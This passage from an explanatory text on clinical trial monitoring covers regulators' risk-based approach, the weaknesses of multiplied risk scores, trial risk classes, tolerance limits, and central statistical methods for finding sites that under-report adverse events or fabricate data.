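Whether a sponsor should use this permission depends on the trial. In its 2013 guidance, FDA considers objective endpoints, such as death or a laboratory value, more suitable for remote checking than endpoints that need interpretation. Even checking consent doesn't always require a visit, because a site can upload the signed page, or the monitor can compare the date of consent with the date of the first study procedure. But someone still has to read the patients' files to find events that a site failed to report, and under E6(R3) reading them remotely counts as site monitoring.

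### Proportionality

A safeguard is proportionate if the effort it takes matches the harm it could prevent to participants or to the trial's result. The first argument for proportionate safeguards is cost. According to EMA's draft paper, quoted in Outsourcing-Pharma's *EMA aims to spark debate on quality in clinical trials* (2011), the cost of improving quality "becomes ever higher as perfection is approached". Beyond some point, the sponsor would do more good by spending the same money on reducing another risk.

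Two versions of the blood-pressure trial could each have 200 patients but carry different risks. One compares two drugs that doctors already prescribe, at the usual doses. The other gives a new compound to patients with kidney failure, at hospitals that have rarely run trials. FDA's guidance lists seriously ill patients, a product with little safety experience and inexperienced investigators among the reasons for monitoring more intensively. A sponsor that used one routine for both trials might send a monitor to every site once a month. That might well be too seldom for the new compound, at least while the first patients are starting treatment, and is probably more often than the risks justify for the familiar drugs. The week-12 reading decides the result in both trials, so the sponsor should make sure in each that it matches the file.

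Proportionate checking matches monitoring to risk, so a sponsor that halves its monitoring visits in every trial to save money is not doing it. In 2013 FDA wrote that a risk-based approach "does not suggest any less vigilance". It added in 2023 that sponsors should also monitor unlikely risks if the consequences would be serious. For example, a rare allergic reaction may never occur in the trial, but the site still has to be able to recognize and report one.

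Sometimes the proportionate response to a risk is to prevent the error rather than monitor for it. For example, the sponsor can prevent errors from badly fitting blood pressure cuffs by sending every site several sizes before the trial starts.

The approach is weakest against unforeseen risks, because a sponsor that checks only what it has judged critical will miss errors wherever that judgement was wrong. FDA therefore wants plans to be broad enough to pick up new risks during the trial. In 2013 it noted that central review of non-critical data can reveal serious problems, including signs of fabrication. Checking some data that seem unimportant takes time, but without those checks a sponsor has little chance of discovering that its risk assessment was mistaken.

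### What the regulators did not relax

The revisions gave sponsors more discretion over monitoring. Several other protections still apply to every trial, whatever its risk, according to EMA's text of E6(R3):

- An ethics committee has to approve the trial before anyone enrols, and only members who are independent of the sponsor and the investigator should vote. The committee continues to review the trial while it runs, at intervals that depend on the risk to participants.
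- Every participant, or a legal representative, has to give informed consent before taking part. In an emergency that makes this impossible, consent should follow as soon as possible.
- The sponsor may hire a contractor to do the monitoring, but remains responsible for the quality of the data and has to supervise the contractor.
- Nobody may monitor a site while taking part in the trial's clinical conduct there. The same applies to a data scientist who works only on the pooled data.
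- Auditors have to be independent of the trial or process they examine.
- Sponsors and investigators have to keep the essential records and open them to regulators on request.

Some of these duties allow proportionality in how people carry them out. For example, the sponsor may choose how its monitors confirm consent, but it can't decide that consent is unimportant in a low-risk trial.

### Audits and inspections behind the monitoring

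If monitors check only part of a trial, someone should find out whether they chose the right part and did the work. FDA's 2013 guidance recommends that sponsors plan audits of the monitoring. It also describes joint visits, on which a supervisor accompanies a monitor and observes the work. A sponsor can choose monitors for these visits at random or because of questions about their reports.

Under E6(R3) the sponsor also decides what its auditors examine. Its audit plan should take account of the trial's importance for an application, the number of participants, the trial's complexity, the risks and any known problems. Regulators shouldn't routinely request the audit reports, because audits are optional. If every report went to the regulator, a sponsor would have a reason to commission fewer audits or to keep auditors away from the sites that worried it most.

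The rule also keeps useful information from people outside the company. Suppose an auditor discovers that the monitor at three sites signed off files she had never opened. If the sponsor judges this serious non-compliance, it should tell the regulator or the ethics committee where the law requires it, and it should describe important quality problems in the trial report. If the sponsor considers the matter minor, the regulator may never hear of it. A regulator can ask for the audit report when it suspects serious non-compliance, but here the report might be its only grounds for suspicion. Some countries require the sponsor to provide a certificate, but it confirms only that an audit took place.

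Official inspections can't fully make up for this. FDA wrote in its 2011 draft that it could not inspect every investigator and that most of its inspections took place after the study had ended. Inspections that late can still protect future patients from a drug approved on bad data, but they can't protect the trial's participants.

Regulators also see few monitoring plans in advance. American rules require sponsors of medical device studies to submit written monitoring procedures with their applications. Drug sponsors may ask FDA about a plan at a meeting but do not have to. So in most drug trials, the sponsor decides which errors matter, how closely to look for them and whether to audit the result, and a regulator examines those decisions later, if at all. Full SDV left less to the sponsor's judgement, which is one argument for it regardless of how many errors it finds.

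### How far practice followed

Companies were slow to change. A survey by the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, published in 2011, found a range of methods in use, but companies still relied mainly on frequent visits to every site, with a review of each patient's data. FDA said these visits usually took place every four to eight weeks in major efficacy trials, about the same as the informal standard of 2003. After E6(R2) came out, CluePoints reported that many companies were still in a "consultation phase", though it supplied monitoring software and so had an interest in urging them to change. Years after FDA had advised against assuming that every trial needed extensive SDV, the federal funder of I-SPY COVID still asked for it.

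Part of the explanation is habit. Sweeney (2021), in workshop slides written before the 2013 texts were final, attributed much of the detail in trial practice, and many of the obstacles to change, to "perceived requirements" and an "oral and written culture". EMA's 2013 paper lists aversion to risk, misunderstanding of the rules, and the use of one model of monitoring for all trials. It also cites the division of work among many contractors, which have their own priorities and often lack clear coordination. A company that wants to monitor differently may have to persuade several contractors.

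Sponsors also wanted to know what an acceptable plan looked like. General advice to be proportionate is of limited help to a manager deciding how many monitoring visits a site needs. In its comments on the draft European recommendations, EFPIA (2016), the European drug industry's association, asked for practical examples of suitable monitoring for a given trial and of protocol wording that would justify adapting safety reporting to the risk. It also pointed to discrepancies between the draft and EMA's 2013 paper.

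The way FDA inspected sponsors may also have encouraged caution. In 2013 its manual for these inspections still referred to site visits and did not discuss centralized monitoring. It directed inspectors to check the monitoring records and whether the sponsor had followed its own procedures. A sponsor that verifies everything can satisfy such an inspector with its visit reports, while one that verifies a sample also has to justify its choices.

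FDA's 2023 answers indicate where an inspector could criticize a risk-based plan. The inspector may ask for the original risk assessment and every later version, and can see whether the sponsor updated it when problems appeared. The inspector can also ask why the sponsor considered the sample representative, whether the monitors did the checks in the plan, and what the sponsor did at its other sites after finding a fault at one. A sponsor that still checks every entry faces fewer of these questions. In principle, an inspector could now object that full checking burdens investigators unnecessarily, contrary to Principle 7, but a company preparing a drug application probably fears that objection much less than an error it missed.

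## Deciding what to check: critical factors, risk scores and tolerance limits

A sponsor that checks only part of a trial has to decide which part, and under E6(R3) that decision starts from the trial's critical-to-quality factors, a term from another ICH guideline. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline E8 (R1) on general considerations for clinical studies* (2022) defines them as attributes of a study "whose integrity is fundamental" to protecting participants, to reliable and interpretable results, and to decisions based on those results. An error in one of these factors could make those decisions unreliable or unethical.

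A larger version of the imaginary blood-pressure trial illustrates this. It enrols 500 participants over two years, 20 at each of 25 hospitals, and compares two approved drugs at their usual doses. Neither the participants nor the nurses know who takes which drug. One of the drugs can raise blood potassium, which can disturb the heartbeat, so patients whose potassium is already high must not take part. The primary endpoint is systolic pressure at week 12.

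### What counts as critical

The sponsor of this trial would probably choose these factors:

- Every participant gives informed consent before the first trial procedure.
- Nobody with high potassium enters the trial. This eligibility rule protects participants directly, whereas some others only make the groups more uniform.
- Nurses measure the week-12 pressure correctly, in nearly all participants, without knowing which drug each one takes.
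- Sites report serious adverse events, such as a hospital stay for an irregular heartbeat, promptly and completely.

The list would leave out the participants' height and a sleep questionnaire that serves a minor secondary aim. Whether a measurement is critical depends on the trial. Weight matters little here, but it would be critical if the dose depended on it. The British government guidance *Oversight and monitoring activities* suggests asking whether an error in the item would harm participants' safety and the trial's results.

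E8(R1) warns sponsors not to clutter the list of critical factors with minor issues, such as data for a long series of secondary objectives. Sponsors are tempted to add them because nobody gets into trouble for calling one more item critical, but a sponsor with forty critical factors is close to checking everything again.

The guideline also lists 18 points to consider when choosing the factors. Only one is about how much to monitor. Most of the others concern the design, such as whether the trial addresses a relevant question and has enough participants, and a monitor visiting a hospital cannot fix design flaws. The European Medicines Agency's text therefore recommends open discussion during planning, with site staff and patients as well as the sponsor's own experts, and discourages relying on checklists alone. For instance, a coordinator might point out that many older patients will miss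 the week-12 visit if they have to come without breakfast. A checklist would not supply this information, which matters because E8(R1) names keeping participants in the study as a key critical factor.

### Six steps from risk to report

A critical factor is something the sponsor wants to protect, and a risk is something that could damage it. Section 3.10.1 of EMA's text of E6(R3) sets out six steps for managing risks. In the blood-pressure trial they might go as follows:

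1. Identify. The sponsor looks for risks in every process and computer system, from patient selection to the work of contractors. It finds that sites may misread a potassium result, that nurses may use the wrong cuff, and that participants may miss the week-12 visit.
2. Evaluate. The sponsor judges each risk in the light of the existing controls. The laboratory already phones the site about dangerous potassium results, for example.
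3. Control. The sponsor programs the randomization system to refuse any patient without an acceptable potassium result. It sends each site three cuff sizes and sets a limit for missing readings.
4. Communicate. The nurses need to know why the cuff matters, and the laboratory needs to know that the randomization system depends on its results.
5. Review. At intervals, the sponsor asks whether the randomization check and the extra cuffs are working, and whether new risks have appeared.
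6. Report. If many nurses have used the wrong cuff anyway, the sponsor describes the problem and its response in the trial report.

Identification continues throughout the trial, so the sponsor may go through the steps more than once.

### Risk scores and why multiplying them misleads

E6(R3) names likelihood, detectability and impact but gives no formula for combining them. A common method, which comes from engineering, is to score each from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. A hard-to-detect error gets a high detection score, because it can do harm for longer. In the blood-pressure trial, the scores before any new controls might look like this:

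| Risk | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse uses the wrong cuff | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |
| Site fails to report a hospital stay | 2 | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| Patient with high potassium enters | 2 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Site mistypes a participant's height | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Week-12 reading is missing | 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Participant never signed the consent form | 2 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

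Few doctors would agree with this ranking, under which a mistyped height deserves as much attention as a patient whom the drug could kill, and twice as much as a participant who never consented.

The arithmetic is at fault because the scores are ordinal, so they put things in order but do not measure the distance between them. An impact of 5 is worse than an impact of 1, but not necessarily five times worse. The sponsor could have labelled the five levels of impact 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 instead. The levels would be in the same order, but the potassium risk would score 400 against 20 for the height, and the unreported hospital stay would overtake the wrong cuff at the top of the table. Because the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of labels, it is a poor basis for deciding where monitors go.

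Multiplying ratings to get a risk score also distorts the value of a control. Training that lowers a likelihood rating from 2 to 1 halves the score, while a software check that lowers another from 5 to 4 reduces the score by only a fifth. Yet the software check might prevent fifty errors and the training only one.

Multiplication does make sense for real quantities. If the sponsor expects sites to enrol five patients with high potassium, and the laboratory's phone call to stop four out of five before their first dose, it should expect one patient to take the drug. Such estimates may be wrong, but people can compare them with what happens and correct them, which they can't do with a likelihood score of "2". Where no sensible estimate exists, the sponsor can keep the three judgements separate and require a control for every risk with the highest impact, however unlikely it is.

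ECRIN's *Risk Based Monitoring Toolbox* (2015), a catalogue from a European clinical research network, lists several other scales. A Nordic guideline rates probability and severity on three levels, and a French score rates a study's logistics, impact and resources from 0 to 40. The French hospitals that use this score first rate the danger to patients on a separate scale. This is sensible because a low score for easy logistics then can't hide a dangerous treatment.

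### Three classes of trial

A sponsor can assess risk with rules instead of arithmetic. In 2009 Brosteanu and colleagues published a scheme that places a whole trial in one of three risk classes. The assessor first compares the risk of the treatment with that of ordinary medical care. The assessor then looks for other indicators of risk to patients or results, and checks whether the trial's procedures are robust, meaning that they are simple and the primary endpoint is reliable and easy to assess.

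| Class | Which trials | Visits to each site | What monitors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1, high risk | Treatment markedly riskier than ordinary care, or riskier with another risk indicator | Close to full monitoring, with as many visits as the checks need and at least one a year | Only slightly less than full monitoring, which covers every entry for every patient |
| K2, intermediate | All trials that are neither K1 nor K3 | One to open the site, one after the first one or two patients, then generally at least one a year, or three if the site has noticeable problems | Existence and consent of all patients; other key data for at least 20%, or 50% at a site with problems; every entry for one patient |
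| K3, low risk | Treatment about as risky as ordinary care, no other risk indicator, robust procedures | One during the trial; a meeting or written instructions can replace the opening visit | Existence and consent of all patients recruited by then; other key data for at least 20% |

The scheme also provides for extra visits if central monitoring finds a problem. Brosteanu and colleagues later compared its monitoring for K2 and K3 with full monitoring in a randomized study, ADAMON.

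Three of the 11 trials in that study were K3. One of them compared stapling with hand stitching for closing an ileostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen that drains the bowel. According to its protocol, *Hand-suture versus stapling for closure of loop ileostomy*, the key data were consent, eligibility, the treatment given, the primary and secondary endpoints, and serious adverse events. A trial in babies born before 27 weeks of pregnancy was only K2, because the class depends on the risk that the trial adds, and such babies are in great danger with or without it.

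The blood-pressure trial belongs in K2. Both drugs are in ordinary use, but a mistake about potassium could seriously harm a participant. Von Niederhäusern and colleagues counted the monitoring findings of the trial unit in Basel. The unit uses an adapted version of the scheme that includes critical eligibility criteria among the risk indicators. Monitors visit its high-risk trials after the first patients and then at regular intervals, and they usually check consent and safety data for every participant.

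At a hospital with 20 participants, a 20% sample is four files. If the staff make the same mistake with half of their participants, a random four will include at least one case 96% of the time. If the mistake affects only two participants, the sample will miss both 63% of the time. Because such a sample usually finds repeated mistakes but often misses isolated ones, the scheme has monitors check consent for all participants. In K3, however, nobody checks consent at the site for participants who join after the only visit.

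A study's risk class may not predict how many errors monitors will find. In Basel, the nine high-risk studies tended to have fewer findings than the others. Experienced staff and an electronic database were also associated with fewer findings, but the Basel scheme uses these factors only to set the length of a visit, not the class or the number of visits. Von Niederhäusern and colleagues concluded that the scheme gives too little weight to the factors that most increase findings. This is weak evidence against the classes, because they judged it by looking at graphs of 43 studies and most of the findings were administrative or about consent. A dangerous treatment can justify close monitoring even at a hospital that makes few mistakes.

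### A tolerance limit for the whole trial

A quality tolerance limit applies to the trial as a whole. If the trial exceeds the limit, the sponsor has to find out whether there is a systematic fault and decide whether to act, but does not have to stop the trial.

Suppose that similar trials lost about 5% of their week-12 readings, so the sponsor expects 25 missing readings among 500 participants. The trial's statistician calculates that the trial needs 460 readings to have a good chance of detecting the difference between the drugs. The sponsor therefore sets the limit at 40 missing readings, or 8%.

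The proportion of missing readings will vary by chance even if nothing is wrong. With 500 participants, its standard error, a measure of that variation, is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 / 500, or about 1 percentage point. The 8% limit is about three standard errors above the expected 5%, so chance alone will seldom push the proportion past it. With 50 participants, the standard error is about 3 points, and the same limit is only one standard error above 5%. The table gives the chance of exceeding 8% if the true rate is 5% and if it is 10%, which would be a serious problem.

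| Participants due for week 12 | Standard error, in points | Missing readings that pass 8% | Alarm if true rate is 5% | Alarm if true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.1 | 5 | 10% | 57% |
| 100 | 2.2 | 9 | 6% | 68% |
| 200 | 1.5 | 17 | 2% | 79% |
| 500 | 1.0 | 41 | 0.2% | 92% |

With 50 participants, one in ten sound trials would set off a false alarm. In practice, false alarms would be more common, because a sponsor that checks every month has more chances to get one, and one nurse's illness can cause a site to miss several readings at once.

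A limit that changes with the size of the trial works better. Xie and colleagues derive one by minimizing the probability of a wrong verdict. Let λ₁ be the number of missing readings to expect if the trial is in trouble, λ₂ the number if it is sound, and P₁ and P₂ the probabilities that the sponsor gives to each beforehand. For counts of this kind the best limit is

(λ₁ − λ₂ + ln(P₂/P₁)) / ln(λ₁/λ₂).

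Suppose the sponsor is 90% confident that the true rate is 5%, and thinks it is 10% otherwise. For 500 participants, λ₁ is 50 and λ₂ is 25, which gives a limit of 39 missing readings, close to the 8% already chosen. The limit is 17.6 readings, or about 9%, for 200 participants and 6.8, or nearly 14%, for 50. So the sponsor should investigate if 7 of the first 50 readings are missing, but not if 5 are.

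The higher early limit reduces false alarms at 50 participants to about 1%, but it would miss a true rate of 10% about three times in four. Any limit is less reliable with 50 participants than with 500, yet by the time the figures are reliable, most of the missing readings can no longer be recovered. Early in the trial, the sponsor will probably learn more by asking sites why each participant missed the visit.

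Sponsors should also record why they chose a limit. Xie and colleagues complain that sponsors typically do not, and cite a rule of thumb from TransCelerate, the drug companies' non-profit, which marks a site as high-risk if its dropout rate is 30% above or below the expected rate. The rule did not make clear whether the 30% is relative or absolute, so if the expected rate is 10%, the upper limit could be 13% or 40%.

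Even a well-founded limit can miss problems that don't change the total it is set on. If 20 participants in each of the two groups miss their reading, the comparison is probably still fair. If 35 miss it in one group and 5 in the other, the total is still 40, but the drug may be making people too ill to attend. Someone outside the trial team, such as an independent data monitoring committee, should therefore look at the groups separately.

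### Limits for the trial, indicators for the sites

Key risk indicators measure similar things at each site. CT Toolkit's *Trial Management and Monitoring*, a British guide, describes them as metrics that predict risks to a trial's quality or safety, with thresholds that trigger actions such as extra data checks or a site visit. The same measure can be used for a single site and for the whole trial, but for different purposes.

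If every hospital loses two of its 20 week-12 readings, no hospital stands out, but the trial has lost 50 readings, or 10%, and has passed its limit. The cause is probably something all the sites share, such as an inconvenient visit schedule, so the sponsor should consider changing the protocol. If instead one hospital loses 10 readings and each of the others loses one, the total is 34, or 6.8%, which is within the limit. The sponsor would miss this problem by checking only the tolerance limit, but with an indicator for each site, it would know to send a monitor to that hospital.

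### The monitoring plan

Under E6(R3), the monitoring plan should also cover important data from outside the sites, such as the potassium results from a central laboratory. The trial's protocol usually contains a summary of the plan. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a guideline on protocol content, recommends that the protocol give the frequency and procedures of monitoring, or explain why there will be no monitoring.

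Monitoring plans differ considerably in practice. *Study protocol for a multicenter prospective randomized-controlled trial* describes LUMOS, a low to medium risk trial of an app that prepares patients for surgery. Monitors visit each site once or twice a year and check every consent form and the key data of one patient in five. The sponsor can raise that share to half at a site with repeated problems. The protocol for *The effect of an adjunct psychosomatic intervention on perceived pain* classes that trial as low-risk but plans one visit before it starts and five more at six-month intervals. Its monitors verify consent, eligibility, the primary endpoints and adverse events for every participant, and 20% of the remaining data. A K3 trial might have had a single visit per site, so a manager can infer little from "low risk" alone about how much monitoring to arrange.

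ECRIN cites a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, who applied four strategies for reduced verification to the data of 30 finished trials. They preferred to verify everything at a participant's first visits and only the critical forms after that, because this found more critical errors relative to its cost than the other three strategies. They could count the errors that each strategy might have detected, but couldn't observe how sites would have behaved under it.

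For the blood-pressure trial, the plan could fit on one page:

| Item | What the sponsor will do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Treat the trial as K2 | Familiar drugs, but a dangerous eligibility error is possible |
| Prevention | Block randomization without an acceptable potassium result; supply three cuff sizes; phone participants in week 11 | These errors are cheaper to prevent than to find |
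| Visits | Open each site in person; return after its first two participants; then visit once a year, or three times if there are problems | Early visits catch misunderstandings before they spread |
| Checks for all participants | Confirm that each exists and consented; verify the first and week-12 pressures | The 1,000 pressure entries take about 8 hours at half a minute each |
| Checks for a sample | At each site, read four randomly chosen files for missed hospital stays and verify other key data; verify every entry in one of the four; extend to ten files if there are problems | Finds habits, including some in data that the sponsor did not consider critical |
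| Central checks | Compare all potassium results with the laboratory's file; review missing readings, deviations and adverse events by site every month | Shows which sites need an extra visit |
| Tolerance limit | Investigate if 7 of the first 50, 18 of the first 200 or 41 of all 500 week-12 readings are missing | The trial needs 460 readings |
| Communication | Send the plan to monitors, data managers and the laboratory, and a one-page summary to the sites | They have to act on it |
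| Review | Reassess the risks after 50 participants, then every six months, and after any protocol change or safety warning | The first assessment may be wrong |
| Report | List important problems, any breach of the limit and the response in the trial report | E6(R3) requires it |

### Three hard cases

The plan works if the sponsor has foreseen the important risks. Suppose the sponsor's only concern about blinding was that someone might see a label. One of the drugs makes participants urinate more often, and nurses at several hospitals begin to guess who takes it. When a reading seems too high for that drug, they measure again and record the lower figure, which biases the primary endpoint. Every entry still matches its source record, no reading is missing, and the tolerance limit gives no warning.

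A periodic review might not reveal this, because reviewers see mainly the data the plan required, and nobody is collecting signs of guesswork. A monitor might notice crossed-out readings in one of the four files. Statistical tests on all the data, including data nobody thought important, might also show an odd pattern. According to ECRIN, such tests can detect unexpected problems but often flag things that hardly matter to the trial, and following these up takes time. The Basel monitors feared that they visited too seldom to notice systematic errors, and they would miss an error of this kind.

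Review works better when a factor becomes critical during the trial. For example, after 300 participants have enrolled, another trial might report that one of the drugs may damage the liver. If monitors had been checking routine liver tests only in the sample, the sponsor could add the tests to the critical factors, check every new result and send monitors back to the earlier files. The Basel unit requires a new risk assessment after any substantial change to a trial, which would apply if the sponsor amended the protocol. Still, a review can only recover what the hospitals recorded. If the protocol had never required liver tests, there would be no earlier results to check, and the new plan would not help participants who had already suffered damage.

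The assessor may also gain from a low score, for example if the assessor is a project manager who has to keep within a budget. Over two years, K2 would require at least 100 visits to the 25 hospitals: one to open each site, one after the first participants join and two annual visits. K3 could require only 25. The manager could move the trial from K2 to K3 just by deciding that the potassium rule is an ordinary eligibility criterion. A contractor that charges by the visit would instead gain from a high score.

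Researchers have tested how reproducible some of the scales are, using 53 trial protocols for Brosteanu and colleagues' scale and 200 for a French one. Such studies can show whether assessors put the same protocol in the same class, but not what they would do with their own budget at stake. Periodic review helps little if the same manager carries it out, and in some models the assessment is mostly done once, during set-up, according to *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*.

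A better safeguard is to have someone without a stake in the budget agree to the risk class. In ADAMON, the study team and each trial's own team had to agree on the risk analysis, and ADAMON paid the extra monitoring costs. E8(R1) recommends having experts outside the sponsor challenge the study's design, and they could review the risk assessment at the same time. However, Section 3.10 of E6(R3) does not require an independent assessor, so a sponsor may leave the decision to the manager who has to pay for the visits.

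## Centralized monitoring: finding problem sites from the data

The blood-pressure trial's monitoring plan includes monthly central checks, in which the sponsor's staff work from the pooled database and don't visit any hospitals. A monitor at a hospital can compare its entries with its files, but not with other hospitals' data. *Bayesian central statistical monitoring using finite mixture models in multicenter clinical trials* gives this limitation as an argument against relying on visits and full SDV. For example, if a hospital's only cuff is too small, the pooled data might show that its average pressure is several points above the other hospitals'.

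Sponsors use three methods to find such problems. Key risk indicators track a few measures the sponsor chose in advance, such as missed assessments. Statistical comparison runs many tests on most or all of the data to find sites that differ from the rest in ways nobody predicted. In medical review, a doctor reads individual patients' data for things that make no clinical sense.

### Key risk indicators

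*Does Central Monitoring Lead to Higher Quality?* (De Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2022) studied nine indicators that many companies use. The table shows five of them.

| Indicator | Calculation for each site | What an unusual value may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event rate | Non-serious adverse events divided by patient visits | Staff don't ask patients about events or don't record them |
| Missed assessments | Assessments marked as not done, divided by all those with an answer | Staff misunderstand the protocol, or let patients opt out |
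| Data-entry delay | Average days from visit to entry, for the last 60 forms | Staff are too busy |
| Early withdrawals | Patients who left early, divided by visits after randomization | Staff manage patients badly, or patients have more adverse events |
| Screening failures | Patients who failed screening, divided by all those screened | Staff misunderstand the entry criteria, or screen unsuitable patients for the fee |

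A site that crosses an indicator's threshold may get a triggered visit, but a fixed threshold is unfair to small sites. If 10% of patients normally drop out, a site with 10 patients has about a 7% chance of losing at least 30% of them by chance, while a site with 100 patients has almost no chance of this. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues, 2025), a review of 24 papers, describes a funnel plot that solves this problem. The plot shows each site's rate against its number of patients, with limits that narrow as the number grows.

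Sponsors also have to choose whether an indicator covers all data since the start of the trial or only recent data. Suppose a site reported no adverse events in its first 100 visits, was retrained, and then reported the usual 0.8 per visit over the next 100. Its cumulative rate is 0.4 per visit, so it still looks like it is under-reporting. An indicator that covers only the latest visits would show that the retraining had worked.

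The choice of indicators depends on which risk most concerns the sponsor. In CAPRIVI, an observational study of an antibiotic for pneumonia, the organizers considered invented data the greatest risk to quality. According to *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia*, they looked for sites that enrolled several patients on the same day, recorded the same pattern of visits for several patients, or had very few missing values, queries or adverse events. None of these signs proves that a site invented data. Few missing values, for example, can also mean that the site has a careful coordinator.

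### Medical review of individual patients

A medical reviewer reads all of one patient's data together, rather than one variable across many patients. In the blood-pressure trial, the reviewer might see that a patient started an antibiotic and a steroid in week 6 but has no illness recorded as an adverse event. Each entry is plausible by itself, and the site's totals may look normal, but the patient's entries together suggest that the site left something out. The reviewer then asks the site what the medicines were for.

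Software can flag patients for review. Tiikkainen, Collin and Koneswarakantha (2026), in *Enhancing Data Quality in Clinical Trials*, give two examples from CTAS, a free program that several drug companies developed together. One patient's weight dropped suddenly and then returned to its earlier level, probably because of a typing error. Another had unusually variable bilirubin, a measure of liver function. If the site recorded this correctly, the patient may need attention.

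Medical review takes a doctor's time for every patient, and the reviewer can use only what the site has entered. If the site had left out the antibiotic as well as the illness, the reviewer would have seen no sign of the illness. The studies described below tested only the other two methods.

### Comparing each site with all the others

Statistical comparison starts with standard tests for each variable at each site. Some compare averages, and others compare how much values vary, how many are missing, or how strongly two measurements are correlated. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, also checked for rounding and for visits on weekends and holidays. Repeated measurements that vary too little can be a sign of fabrication, because people who invent readings tend to keep them close to the average.

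Some tests examine several variables together. A patient's height of 150 cm and weight of 110 kg may each be within the normal range for a trial, while the combination is rare. The Mahalanobis distance can detect such combinations because it measures how far a patient is from the average, taking into account how the variables normally vary together.

Not every test suits every variable. Benford's law gives the expected frequency of first digits in many kinds of data, but it doesn't fit systolic blood pressure in a trial of high blood pressure. The law predicts that about 30% of values start with 1, and nearly all of these pressures do. Honest data would therefore fail the test, so the claim by Fronc and colleagues that departures from the law imply fraud is wrong for blood pressure.

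The next step is to allow for the size of each site and for normal differences between sites. A mixed-effects model does both. Suppose systolic pressure averages 152 across the trial and 146 at one hospital. Individual patients vary with a standard deviation σ of 15. The true averages of sound hospitals vary with a standard deviation τ of 3, for example because some treat older people. For a hospital with n patients, the model divides the difference of 6 points by

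√(τ² + σ²/n).

The result is 1.3 for a hospital with 20 patients and 1.9 for one with 400, both below 2, a common threshold. Without τ, the results would be 1.8 and 8.0, and a statistician would flag most large hospitals for having slightly different patients.

The tests then have to be combined, because there are far too many to follow up one by one. In de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, the software ran 838 tests at each of 60 sites. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, more than 50,000 tests would produce about 2,500 false alarms. The software instead calculates a weighted geometric mean of each site's p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the site is sound. If p_j is the result of test j and w_j its weight, the mean is

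exp(Σ w_j ln p_j / Σ w_j).

Tests that largely measure the same thing get less weight. Suppose three independent tests with equal weights give p-values of 0.5, 0.04 and 0.001. Their geometric mean is 0.027. At a sound site, three such tests would give a mean that low only about 0.14% of the time, so the overall p-value is 0.0014. The site's score is minus the base-10 logarithm of the overall p-value, or 2.9. The software flags scores above 1.3, which correspond to overall p-values below 0.05. Since real tests are rarely independent, the software estimates the overall p-value by resampling.

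The study team then has to find out which tests produced the high score and whether there is an innocent explanation, such as a hospital that treats sicker patients. If there isn't, they call or visit the site. Depending on what they find, they may correct entries, retrain staff, replace a faulty device or, in a case of fraud, close the site.

### A site with too few serious adverse events

Suppose 20 hospitals enrol 40 patients each in another trial and report an average of 0.3 serious adverse events per patient. The sponsor expects about 12 events from each hospital, but one has reported only 4. If events occur independently and at the same rate everywhere, the number at each hospital follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of 4 or fewer is

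e⁻¹² × (1 + 12 + 12²/2 + 12³/6 + 12⁴/24) = 0.0076,

or about 0.8%. With 20 sound hospitals, a sponsor that flags every count of 4 or fewer should expect 20 × 0.0076, or about 0.15 false alarms, which is roughly one in every seven such trials. A higher threshold would catch more hospitals that under-report, at the price of more false alarms.

| Flag a hospital that reports | Expected false alarms among 20 sound hospitals | Chance of flagging a hospital that reports half its events | Chance of flagging one that reports a quarter |
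|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 0.15 | 29% | 82% |
| 6 or fewer | 0.9 | 61% | 97% |
| 8 or fewer | 3.1 | 85% | Over 99% |

A sound hospital has a 0.8% chance of reporting so few events. The chance that this hospital is sound is a different figure, which also depends on how common under-reporting is. If one hospital in 20 reports only a quarter of its events and the others report them all, about 85% of flags at the strictest threshold will be correct. If only one in 200 under-reports to that degree, about 35% of flags will be correct.

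The calculation also assumes that sound hospitals all have the same underlying rate, which is unlikely. If their rates follow a gamma distribution (a common assumption) with a standard deviation of 30% of the average, the probability of 4 or fewer events rises from 0.8% to about 4%, and the expected number of false alarms to about 0.8.

The expected number of events also depends on how long patients have been in the trial. If this hospital started late and its patients have been in the trial half as long as the others, the sponsor should expect 6 events, and the chance of 4 or fewer is 29%. A sponsor can allow for this by building imaginary sites from the trial's own patients, as *Protocol deviation outlier estimation combined with generative AI* does for protocol deviations. The program replaces each patient at the site with a random one who has had the same number of visits, repeats this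 1,000 times, and counts how often the imaginary site has a rate as low as the real one. It then adjusts the result for the number of sites tested.

Even after these adjustments, the sponsor doesn't know whether the hospital failed to report events or had healthier patients. If the database shows that the patients are ten years younger than average and take few other medicines, 4 events may be correct. If it shows that they are as ill as patients at other hospitals, and that the hospital has reported few minor events too, under-reporting is more likely. To settle the question, someone has to check the patients' files for hospital stays missing from the database.

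De Viron and colleagues describe a real case of this kind in a 2022 paper. A site in a cancer trial had reported no adverse events in 16 visits. At the trial's average rate, it would have reported 12.8. After the sponsor's staff retrained the site, its total rose to 12 events over 19 visits. Some of these events had begun before the sponsor raised the problem, so the site had been missing them.

A low count of adverse events can identify only some of the sites that under-report, because a hospital with very sick patients can leave out many events and still report more than most. simaerep, the free program for the resampling method, looks for under-reporting only among sites below the trial's average. According to *An Open-Source R Package for Detection of Adverse Events Under-Reporting*, it works adequately after roughly 30% of the study time. But when Merck tested it, 30% of the sites with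 protocol deviations related to adverse events had averages above the trial's, so the program couldn't flag them.

### Tests on fabricated data

On-site visits in ESPS2, a European stroke trial, missed fabricated data on 438 patients at one centre. The trial ran from 1989 to 1995 with 7,040 patients at 60 centres. Most of the 438 were real stroke patients, but the investigator never gave them the trial drugs. For their 2021 paper, de Viron and colleagues gave the trial's database to an analyst who did not know which centre the fraud came from, what it consisted of or how much there was.

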